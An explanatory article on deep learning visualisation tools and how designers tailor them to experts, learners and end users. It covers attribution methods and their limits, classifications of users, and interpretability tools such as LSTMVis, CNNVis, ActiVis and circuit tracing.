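# Deep learning visualisation tools for experts and non-experts: how the intended audience shapes their design

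## What these tools show and why the audience matters

Deep learning visualisation tools are programs, many of them interactive web pages, that show what happens inside a neural network. Engineers use them to find faults in the models they build, and students use them to learn how such models work. Related pictures also reach people who see only a model's output, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. An *expert* is a person trained in machine learning who builds, trains, debugs or studies models. A *non-expert* lacks that training, so a radiologist is a *domain expert* but usually also a non-expert. Non-experts include *learners*, who want to understand how networks work, and *end users*, who use a model's output or are affected by it.

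### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on, often after a simple step such as setting negative values to zero. A program sets the weights during training. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (a procedure called backpropagation) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each point inside it, change with every input.

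Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) mostly handle images. Their characteristic step is to slide a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid called an activation map. Wang, Turko and colleagues explain in *CNN Explainer* (2020), their paper on a teaching tool of the same name, that early layers pick up simple features such as edges and later layers pick up more complex ones such as car headlights.

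A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because the last word splits into "em" and "powers". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, a step called attention lets each token draw information from earlier ones, with a score for how relevant each of them is. Several of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again. A chat window shows only the finished reply and none of these steps. It also doesn't show that the model computes a prediction at every position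 in the input, not only at the last one, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### What the tools can draw

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field before large language models dominated it, and most of its catalogue still applies. The simplest visualisation it covers is a diagram of the architecture, with boxes for operations and lines for the data that flows between them. The diagram shows which calculations feed into which, but not what the network has learned. In large models, the lines cross so often that the diagram is called a "hairball".

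Training curves are line charts of error and accuracy, with a new point after each pass through the training data. They show a developer whether a model is still improving or has begun to memorise its examples, but not why it gets a particular input wrong.

Tools draw activations as heatmaps or as scatter plots in which each dot is one input, positioned by an algorithm that reduces thousands of numbers per input to two. Both show how the network responded to those inputs, but they do not establish that later layers use the patterns shown. The scatter plots need extra care because, as Hohman and colleagues note, popular algorithms for this reduction are sensitive to their settings.

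Attention patterns appear as lines or grids linking each token to the ones it drew on. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites work on the language model BERT in which some attention heads followed particular grammatical relations. Researchers disagree about whether attention patterns explain a prediction. The dispute, summarised in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), began when Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions. Their critics replied that a pattern can be *an* explanation without being the only one. An attention picture shows how strongly one step weighted each token, but to learn whether the output depended on a heavily weighted passage, someone has to remove the passage and run the model again.

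Feature visualisations are images that strongly activate one unit of a network. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise the unit's activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) rewired an image classifier so that its visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changed. They also found that, even in unaltered networks, the synthetic images are processed along largely different paths from natural ones. A feature visualisation therefore shows that one artificial input strongly activates the unit, but it is weak evidence of how the unit responds to photographs.

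### Attributions

Attributions are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and they are usually drawn as a heatmap or bar chart. The simplest kind for images is a gradient saliency map, which marks the pixels where a slight change would most alter the output.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a model's output without examining the model's internals. It makes many variants of one input by deleting words or greying out patches, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the variants closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

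SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the input's features one at a time and note how far each moves the prediction. Because the order of revealing can matter, each feature's score is its average over all orders. The scores then add up exactly:

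sum of all scores = prediction for this input − average prediction

Attributions of this kind show how one method, with one chosen point of comparison, divides the credit for one output, but not what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, the share of their credit limit that applicants have borrowed, and its score rises until that share reaches 30 per cent, then falls. An applicant at 40 per cent may still score above average, in which case SHAP gives the feature a positive value even though borrowing more would lower the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, for reasonably rich models such as neural networks, SHAP and methods with the same additive properties can do no better than random guessing at such what-if questions. They propose changing the input and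 querying the model many times to see how the output changes.

Methods also disagree with one another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heatmap means little until its maker states them.

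Inspecting a saliency map more closely does little to show whether it reflects what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still produced practically the same maps, which resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result depends on the images and task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built to control for this. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a newer concern about maps that seem right. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a heatmap may highlight a lesion because it is conspicuous, whether or not it informs the task.

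Both experts and non-experts read too much into these visualisations. Lincroft and colleagues cite one study in which end users mistook highlighted regions for causes, and another in which machine learning practitioners relied on the methods for more than they can support.

### An engineer, a student and a loan applicant

An engineer whose image classifier keeps confusing two classes needs a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to images of each true class. The engineer then needs to see the misclassified images, and perhaps to compare the activations that the two classes produce. All of this has to come from the engineer's own model and data, because a simplified substitute may not have the fault and an animated lesson on convolution would only be a distraction.

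A student who asks what a convolution does needs to see little more than one kernel, one patch of image and the arithmetic that combines them. CNN Explainer opens with the whole network, animates the sliding kernel when the student clicks a neuron, and shows the multiplication with real numbers only after another click. Confusion matrices or an explanation of training would distract this student. Wang and colleagues left backpropagation out of the tool, partly because they judged that explaining it well would need designs that are hard to combine with the rest.

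A loan applicant who has been refused needs to know which facts counted, in order to contest any that are wrong, and what difference would have changed the result. The applicant does not need to see the model's layers and kernels. European law now supports this approach. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after failing an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing an algorithm is not enough, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. A full account of every step is also insufficient, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

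American rules require less. Lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific principal reasons for a refusal, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). But they need not describe how or why a stated factor counted against the applicant, according to an archived CFPB post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. A ranked list of SHAP scores seems to suit such a notice, but it is a poor guide for an applicant deciding what to change, given what Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

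When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. A practitioner may be able to read a small probabilistic network, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. They add that nobody can understand a prediction from thousands of weights.

### Choices that recur in the designs

Every tool-maker has to decide whether to show a real model or a reduced one. CNN Explainer runs a small but working network that sorts images into ten classes. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, an old and modest language model, in the user's browser. Lincroft and colleagues describe the trade-off between running a small model live in the browser, on whatever the learner types, and replaying recordings from a large one. Running the large model live requires a remote server, which somebody has to maintain.

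Designers also have to decide how much to show at once. Transformer Explainer displays one block and one attention head at a time and hides the mathematics until the user clicks, a technique called progressive disclosure. Tools for experts tend to show several linked views on the screen so that users can check a pattern in one against another. Hohman and colleagues warned that this can also overwhelm people, even though most users of the tools they were writing about know the field.

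Some tools offer no guidance, while others lead the user through a fixed storyline. No script exists for an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault. Beginners may not know what to click, so Transformer Explainer gives them a card of step-by-step text linked to parts of the picture. But readers following a full script cannot freely try their own cases, as Cho and colleagues say of interactive articles.

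Some tools let people intervene as well as look. The mildest intervention is to change the input. Transformer Explainer also has a slider for temperature, the setting that makes the choice of next token more or less random. A few research tools let experts alter activations inside the model to test whether it uses a pattern or merely contains it.

Designers can easily misjudge the last choice, the vocabulary their tool assumes. Cho and colleagues built Transformer Explainer for non-experts, but *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which presents another teaching tool, lists it among those that "target researchers or more knowledgeable audiences" and says that lay users rely on blog posts and videos.

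### Kinds of evidence

Resolving disagreements like that one requires data from users, and the available studies address different questions. Technical checks, such as randomising a network's weights, involve no users. They test whether a picture depends on the model. If it doesn't, it doesn't matter whether anyone understands it. Formative studies, which are interviews, surveys or trials held before or during design, show what people believe they need. Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had already studied CNNs, so they had only retrospective accounts of being a beginner.

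Designers' own case studies can show that a tool works when an experienced person uses it. Hohman and colleagues found that such demonstrations were common, but that most papers by AI researchers lacked user studies. Researchers can observe experts at work to find out whether they adopt a tool and interpret it correctly. User ratings measure whether people liked a tool, not whether they learned anything from it.

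Testing whether a tool helps people learn requires a knowledge test and a comparison group. Researchers usually run a between-subjects experiment, in which each participant gets only one of the conditions compared. Cho and colleagues ran one with 90 people, and Lincroft and colleagues ran one with 61. Studies of end users should measure whether an explanation helps them follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Showing that experts and non-experts need different displays requires testing both groups on the same display, and few studies do this.

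## How researchers have classified the users

Dividing users into experts and non-experts puts a radiologist in the same group as someone who has just started a programming course. Researchers have proposed several finer classifications, which differ most over people in the middle. These people include a radiologist who reads a model's suggested diagnosis, a computer science student about to start a first course on neural networks, and a programmer who sends requests to another company's model and builds the replies into a product.

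### Four classifications

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) present a tool of the same name that displays activations in recurrent networks, an older design for handling text. They identified three possible user roles in meetings with a language-processing group and a computational biology group. Architects invent or modify network designs and want to compare the variants. Trainers take a known design and train it on data from a field they know well, as a bioinformatician might. End users apply networks trained by others, and mainly want to explain the results and find out where something went wrong. The examples of end users are data scientists and product engineers, who are far more technical than the patients and loan applicants whom other authors call end users.

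Hohman and colleagues sort people by how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and deploy networks for a living. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and they may train small models or start from downloaded weights. Non-experts typically know nothing about deep learning, though some have technical training in other areas. The groups overlap because a developer may use a tool for non-experts to improve their intuition.

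*A user-based taxonomy for deep learning visualization* (Yu and Shi, 2018) matches each of four user groups with one purpose: teaching concepts for beginners, assessing a network's architecture for practitioners, debugging and improving models for developers, and visual explanation for experts. This makes a catalogue of tools easy to search, but the taxonomy has no category for a beginner who wants an explanation of one prediction.

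Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and divided users into three groups. AI novices use AI products in daily life. Data experts are data scientists and domain experts who use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research, generally without knowing the technical details of the algorithms. AI experts design the algorithms. Design goals for novices include helping them judge how far to trust a system and learn which of their data it uses. Goals for data experts include inspecting and tuning models, and goals for AI experts include debugging them. Mohseni and colleagues say they separate the groups "primarily for organizational convenience" and that a goal can apply to more than one group.

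The placements in the last three columns below follow from the groups' definitions, and several are debatable.

| Classification | Groups | Basis | Radiologist | Computer science student | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strobelt and colleagues | Architects, trainers, end users | Role in working with networks | End user, loosely | No clear place | End user |
| Hohman and colleagues | Model developers, model users, non-experts | Knowledge of deep learning | Non-expert | Non-expert, later a model user | Model user |
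| Yu and Shi | Beginners, practitioners, developers, experts | Type of user, each with one purpose | Beginner by knowledge, expert by purpose | Beginner | Practitioner, loosely |
| Mohseni and colleagues | AI novices, data experts, AI experts | Expertise in AI or in data and its field | Data expert | AI novice | AI novice or data expert |

### Where the classifications disagree

Hohman and colleagues would place a radiologist in their bottom group, non-experts, while Mohseni and colleagues would use their middle group because they count medical knowledge as expertise. The choice of classification could change what a designer builds. Hohman and colleagues note that much of the research for non-experts is educational, so a designer who follows them might start with a lesson on how networks work. A designer who follows Mohseni and colleagues would start with tools for inspecting a model and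 its failures, which seem closer to what a radiologist reading a scan could use.

Teaching students is a main purpose for Hohman and colleagues and for Yu and Shi, but Mohseni and colleagues mention teaching tools only briefly, among "minor goals". They surveyed systems that explain their own decisions, and a student learning about convolution has no decision to make. Strobelt and colleagues leave students out because the user roles they define describe people who already work with networks.

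A programmer who uses a model only through an interface fits Strobelt and colleagues' definition of an end user almost exactly, but fits other classifications poorly. Yu and Shi's practitioners, for example, assess a model's architecture, which such a programmer may be unable to see, let alone change.

People who use finished models, rather than develop them, have become a larger part of the intended audience since these classifications appeared. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) examined 184 papers published between 2016 and 2025 from IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference. They coded the intended users as developers, end users or third parties who evaluate a system from outside. Papers about using a finished model rose from roughly 10 per cent in 2016–18 to 30 per cent in 2022–25.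 End users were rare in the early years, but by 2024–25 they were a main audience in nearly half of the papers about finished models. Plain-language prompts were almost absent from these systems before 2022 but spread quickly afterwards. A doctor or a programmer can now change a model's output by rewording a request, without knowing how to train the model. These figures show whom designers had in mind, which may differ from who used the systems or what those users needed.

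Reviewers also classify the same tool under different audiences. Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis for architects and later added trainers as intended users. Hohman and colleagues discuss it under model users, whom they describe as novices in neural networks. Mohseni and colleagues list a 2018 paper by Strobelt's team, apparently the journal version of the LSTMVis paper, among work for AI experts. A claim about what "tools for experts" have in common therefore depends on which classification it uses.

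### The objection to a single scale

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing people on a line from novice to expert, wherever the boundaries fall, because it draws attention away from what each person knows. Adding a separate group for domain experts helps, but in their view it still divides knowledge too cleanly, because people carry what they know from one field into another. They cite a study of medical practitioners who asked for a primer on AI but already understood from other clinical technology that a model's output would sometimes be wrong, and who could propose test cases for the model.

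Classifying users by job title or role has a different weakness. A "consumer" of a diagnostic model could be a doctor or a patient, and the two need different explanations. Roles also tend to combine what people know with what they want, even though people with different expertise can share a goal. An auditor with much less technical knowledge than a model's creators may also want to examine individual predictions in detail, and nearly everyone involved may want to know whether the model is biased.

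*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) defends classifying users by expertise, arguing that most fall into one of three types and that their expertise directly influences the explanations they require. In its examples, a domain expert asks whether the model is good and needs something simple, such as an accuracy score or a chart of the most important features. A data analyst then asks whether the model has memorised its training data, how uncertain it is and whether it is fair. Assigning the fairness question to the analyst is awkward, since a refused loan applicant has at least as much reason to ask it. Still, a small team can design for three types of user, but probably not for every combination of knowledge and need.

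*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) takes a view closer to that of Suresh and colleagues. It warns that professional titles create "false dichotomies", because developers, theorists and data scientists may all want to understand a model better. It recommends classifying people by their goals, although its four groups (developers, validators, operators and subjects) still sound much like roles.

### Separating what people know from what they want

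Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge and needs independently. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge is theory, which people usually acquire through long education.
- Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory and use tools, which comes with practice.
- Personal knowledge comes from lived experience, and includes memories and values.

People can hold each of the three kinds of knowledge in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject the data concern), and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model). That makes nine combinations, and one person can have several. The milieu is the least familiar context, and Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with lending. They would consider an explanation incomplete if it described a model's components and the bias in its training data but left out the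 history behind that bias, such as redlining, the American practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

The other half of the framework breaks needs into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and building trust in it. Below these are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model;
- check that it complies with rules;
- work out how to act on its output;
- justify an action that the output influenced;
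- learn how it uses one's data;
- learn about a domain;
- contest a decision.

The bottom level consists of five tasks that a person can carry out with a display: judging how reliable one prediction is, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, seeing what information the model uses, seeing how different factors influence its output, and learning its strengths and limitations. A single task can serve several objectives. For example, someone who finds that a prediction is unreliable might use that to decide whether to follow it, or to contest someone else's decision based on it.

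The radiologist has formal and instrumental knowledge of the data domain, and personal knowledge from past patients. The immediate objectives are to decide how much weight to give the model's suggestion and to justify the resulting treatment. Both require judging how reliable this prediction is and knowing where the model tends to fail, so a record of its errors on similar scans would be more useful than a diagram of its layers. A radiologist who notices a recurring error also has the objective of improving the model, which the other classifications mostly assign to people with technical training.

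The programmer probably has instrumental knowledge of machine learning (familiarity with off-the-shelf models) but little formal knowledge. The programmer usually wants to find out why the product gives bad results and how an output affects the rest of the software. If the company starts using the product to screen loan applications, the programmer also has to check that it complies with lending rules. A scale of expertise would not show this new need, because the programmer's knowledge has not changed.

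The framework suits the student less well. Suresh and colleagues include learning about machine learning under the objective of learning about a domain, but none of their five tasks closely matches following the arithmetic of a convolution step by step. They also list computer science students with model developers under formal knowledge of machine learning. The framework records which kinds of knowledge people have but not how much, so a student halfway through a course and a professor can occupy the same cell. The amount matters a great deal for a teaching tool, and the older scales from beginner to expert give some indication of it.

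### What the classifications can and cannot establish

To check their framework, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two people coding each. Every combination of knowledge and context appeared in more than one paper, as did every goal, objective and task. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, but formal knowledge of the milieu, such as an ethicist might have, appeared in only four. Seven papers dealt with contesting a decision. Those papers, and papers on how a model uses people's data, mostly made the legal case for such needs without building anything to meet them. These counts can help researchers find neglected problems, but they are a weak test of the framework because the sample included only papers that discussed users explicitly. Even in this sample, a few needs, such as a company's wish to persuade its users, did not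 fit the framework.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) has since used the three kinds of knowledge and three contexts to describe the participants in other people's studies. It counts a doctor's self-taught knowledge of machine learning as personal knowledge, whereas Suresh and colleagues had coded medical experts' growing familiarity with diagnostic software as instrumental knowledge. The cases differ, but they are similar enough to suggest that different teams could classify the same doctor differently.

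Even if everyone applied a classification in the same way, that would not show that its groups need different displays. If radiologists and programmers both detect more of a model's errors with display A than with display B, then A is the better choice for both groups, even though they differ in what they know. The difference would matter to a designer if programmers did better with B. Until a test of both groups shows such a reversal, a classification is best used as a set of questions to ask before design begins.

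Such tests are rare, partly because researchers choose methods to suit each group. Mohseni and colleagues write that controlled experiments are common with AI novices, while researchers use case studies to collect feedback from domain experts. If researchers test one group and ask the other for opinions, any difference in the results may come from the method. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of the displays that present explanations, found that AI experts were almost absent from studies assessing transparency, while domain experts predominated in studies of helpfulness.

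Some recent work addresses where the boundaries between user groups should lie. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of people with a stake in AI systems and found that the supposed groups are not always clearly distinct. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. It cites evidence that domain experts want brief answers they can act on, whereas newcomers prefer explanations that also cover the domain's concepts. A scale of machine learning expertise would miss this difference, which depends on knowledge of the domain.

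Researchers still use the older groups. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, keeps the three levels of Mohseni and colleagues but applies them only to end users, within a longer list of roles that also includes developers, deployers, regulators and people affected by a system. But Shi has since helped to develop a classification that does not depend on users. In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort visualisations by the part of the model that supplies the data, such as its inputs, structure, activations or outputs. Of the 128 papers they analysed, 93.8 per cent visualised outputs.

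## Reports on tools designed for experts

An engineer whose model is failing can usually see the bad outputs but needs to find their cause inside the network. Three research teams built tools for this in 2016 and 2017, and the tools researchers now use on language models share many of their features. The main record of how people used the early tools comes from their designers, who tend to favour successes in their reports.

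### LSTMVis: searching for a pattern

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called hidden states, that carries information forward from earlier words. Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis to find out what those numbers capture. The tool plots each hidden state as a line along the sentence. A network may have several hundred hidden states, and they acknowledge that more than 500 lines are hard to analyse as a whole. The user therefore starts with a guess and uses it to filter the lines.

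In LSTMVis, a user who suspects that the network tracks noun phrases might drag the cursor across "a little prince" and set a threshold of 0.3. The tool then selects the hidden states that stay at or above 0.3 for all three words. The user can narrow the selection by raising the threshold, or by requiring the states to fall below it on the word before or after the phrase.

The tool then searches the whole data set for other stretches of text with a similar pattern. It ranks them by how many of the user's selected states stay above the threshold throughout the stretch. It shows the top 50 as rows of words, which the user can colour by part of speech. If nearly all of them are noun phrases, this supports the guess, but if they are a mixture, the user revises or drops it.

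Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network trained only to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected a noun phrase, the tool returned almost only noun phrases, and when they selected the start of a verb phrase, it returned mostly verb phrases. They say the tool cannot confirm the hypothesis that the network distinguishes the two types of phrase, so they also worked outside the tool, computing the selected states for every labelled phrase, and found that the two types separated.

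After the public release of LSTMVis, a genomics researcher approached the team about a network that processes DNA sequences. He used the tool mainly for debugging, and noticed that one layer used very few of its hidden states. Conversations with him led the team to add zooming and extra rows of labels, so that users could compare predictions with the right answers.

### CNNVis: fitting a large network on the screen

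An image network can have thousands of neurons in a layer and millions of connections, too many to draw. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe CNNVis, which they designed over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

CNNVis groups neighbouring layers and shows one representative of each group. Within a layer, it calculates each neuron's average activation for every class of image, then clusters neurons whose averages are similar across the classes. It represents a few neurons from each cluster by the image patches that activate them most strongly, with larger patches for more important neurons.

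The tool also simplifies the connections between clusters, bundling those with similar, large weights and hiding the weak ones until the user asks for them. It averages positive and negative weights separately, because a single average could make two strong but opposite influences look like a weak one.

The clustering assumes that neurons with similar activations have similar roles, which is not always true. The researchers therefore asked for a way to correct the clusters. One of them found that a cluster of stripe-detecting neurons included one that detected patches of colour, and dragged it to a more suitable cluster.

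### Diagnosing a failed training run

One of the experts on the CNNVis team had a working network with ten convolutional layers that sorted small photographs into ten classes. He replaced its last activation function and the formula that measures its error, then trained the new version. The error fell for a while and then stuck, with the network still far from accurate. He loaded a snapshot of the stuck network into CNNVis and examined it in four steps:

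1. He coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing during training. Beyond the top two layers they were barely visible, so the weights there had almost stopped changing.
2. He recoloured the connections by the weights themselves and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative.
3. He switched to a grid of activations and found clusters in which every neuron gave zero for every class of image. The proportion of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones.
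4. He looked at the values entering these neurons' last step, which sets negative numbers to zero, and found that they were always negative.

The four observations had one cause. Each layer receives only numbers that are zero or above, because the previous layer turns negatives into zeros. Multiplying these numbers by mostly negative weights gives mostly negative sums, which the layer's last step turns into zeros. Training does not change the weights of a neuron whose output is zero in this way, so the network could not recover by itself.

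The expert added batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales a layer's values, so that they would no longer be mostly negative when they reached the step that removes negatives. The network then trained to an average error of 9.43 per cent, compared with about 11.3 per cent for the original. The two networks also differed in other ways, so batch normalisation may not account for the whole improvement.

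The expert had previously written his own code to print debugging information, and had given up after many attempts. CNNVis showed him that information but did not identify the fault. He chose what to colour and open at each step, and he needed to know how zeros block training to connect what he saw. The designers and their collaborators selected this case, so it does not show how often others would manage such a repair.

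### ActiVis: single examples beside groups

CNNVis summarises how neurons respond to whole classes, but users cannot feed in their own examples, as Kahng, Andrews and colleagues pointed out in *ActiVis* (2017). They developed ActiVis at Facebook, where they held design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some kept test cases with known answers. For instance, a model that detects when someone needs transport should respond to "Let's take a cab". Others preferred to study groups of examples, such as all articles on one topic, because each example consisted of thousands of numbers and was hard to interpret individually.

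The sessions produced six requirements. ActiVis had to accept text, images and numerical data, handle billions of rows, and display architectures more complicated than a chain of layers. It also had to work with many kinds of model without extensive new code, let users define groups to suit their task, and support the study of single examples and groups at the same time.

ActiVis meets the last requirement by drawing groups and single examples in the same way, each as a row of dots with one dot per neuron and darker dots for stronger activations. For a group, each dot shows the neuron's average activation across the group. The user can place an example's row next to a group's and compare them column by column.

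This grid is linked to three other views. Clicking a layer in a diagram of the architecture opens the grid for that layer. Hovering over a group's row in the grid highlights that group's members in a scatter plot of activations. Another panel separates correctly classified examples from misclassified ones, and clicking an example adds it to the grid.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary user, Susan, whose model sorts questions by the type of answer they need. She notices that it often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", like "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all the questions that begin this way and finds no clear pattern in the model's activations for them, which suggests that it has not learned to tell these questions apart. She then trains more models with different settings.

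Three Facebook employees also tried ActiVis on their own models in one-hour sessions. One, a data scientist, saw that some neurons never activated and that some very different texts produced similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but the session did not measure whether this would improve the model.

### Attribution graphs and Circuit Tracer

The neurons of a language model are awkward to display because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network to reproduce part of the model's calculations using *features*. Only a small fraction of the features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features contribute to the model's next token on one prompt.

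The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the likely outputs. It also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the second network failed to reproduce. The strength of the line from one feature to another is a simple product:

effect of A on B = activation of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The effects arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions in the text, but not why attention moved it.

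In one example, the prompt introduces an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" appears to contribute very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly because it influences attention, which the graph leaves out.

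Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines often remain, so the researcher has to follow the important paths and group similar features into "supernodes".

Such a graph describes the steps of a substitute model, though a reader could easily take it for a record of the original model's own steps. On one set of test prompts, the best substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. For each graph, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly, but the substitute may still compute them differently. They therefore alter features in the original model and check whether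 the effects agree with the graph. The results were broadly consistent, with some deviations.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making these graphs, with an interactive display hosted by Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of AI models. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reports that users generated almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* how a user can pin nodes, group them, write labels and set a feature to a new value to see whether the output changes.

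Typing a prompt into the website takes no training, but judging the result requires some knowledge of features, tokens, error nodes and the substitute model. More recent graphs partly explain attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a version that draws attention features as triangles and lists the pairs of features that led each one to link two positions in the text. This adds a missing part of the explanation, but it also gives users a second kind of node to learn.

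### Browsing features and attention heads

Neuronpedia also serves as a reference. It has a page for each feature, with examples of text that activate it, the tokens it makes more likely and a short explanation written by a language model. The explanations can be wrong. Lin describes a feature that an older method had labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also used the tokens that the feature promotes, labelled it "cities" because those tokens were all cities. Users have to check the examples before they rely on a label, and there are many labels to check. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

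*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar browser for attention heads. It opens with a scatter plot in which each dot is one head, and the user chooses what the axes measure. Heads with extreme scores often do something interpretable, so the user picks one, reads the texts on which it is most active, and hovers over a token to see which earlier tokens the head draws on.

In one poem, an attention head linked "gleam" to the line break after "dream". HeadVis can break such a link down into pairs of features, which in this case showed that the head was matching the "ee" sound. To follow this, a user needs to know how attention compares one position with another and what information it then copies, two steps that the display labels with technical abbreviations. Lin and Chanin report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) that Neuronpedia offered HeadVis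 for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads by June 2026.

A third display, the Jacobian lens, lists words for concepts that a model represents internally but may never write. Neuronpedia introduced it in July 2026 with the example of a question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The model answered correctly, and the top entry in the display was "spiders", a word not in the question. Users can swap one concept for another to see whether the answer changes, although in smaller models it is easy to push the swap too far. A list of words is much easier for a non-expert to read than a graph of features, but judging how far to trust it still takes some knowledge of the method.

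### AI agents as users

Some makers now expect AI agents to use their tools. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that computes the data behind its displays. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) offers it to "you (and your agents)" and expects many people to simply tell an agent to use the library. The public release of HeadVis includes the display but not the programs that feed it data, and Luger and colleagues suggest asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to write them. The published guide to circuit-tracer does not mention agents, although it includes commands that an agent could run.

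Other researchers are automating work that users of these displays do by hand. Grouping features into supernodes manually is slow, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to form the groups. They tested it on questions about capitals that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying Texas in order to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The language model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups were as interpretable as those made by people, according to automated measures. They then had it annotate 1,000 graphs and used a language model to select those that deserved a person's attention.

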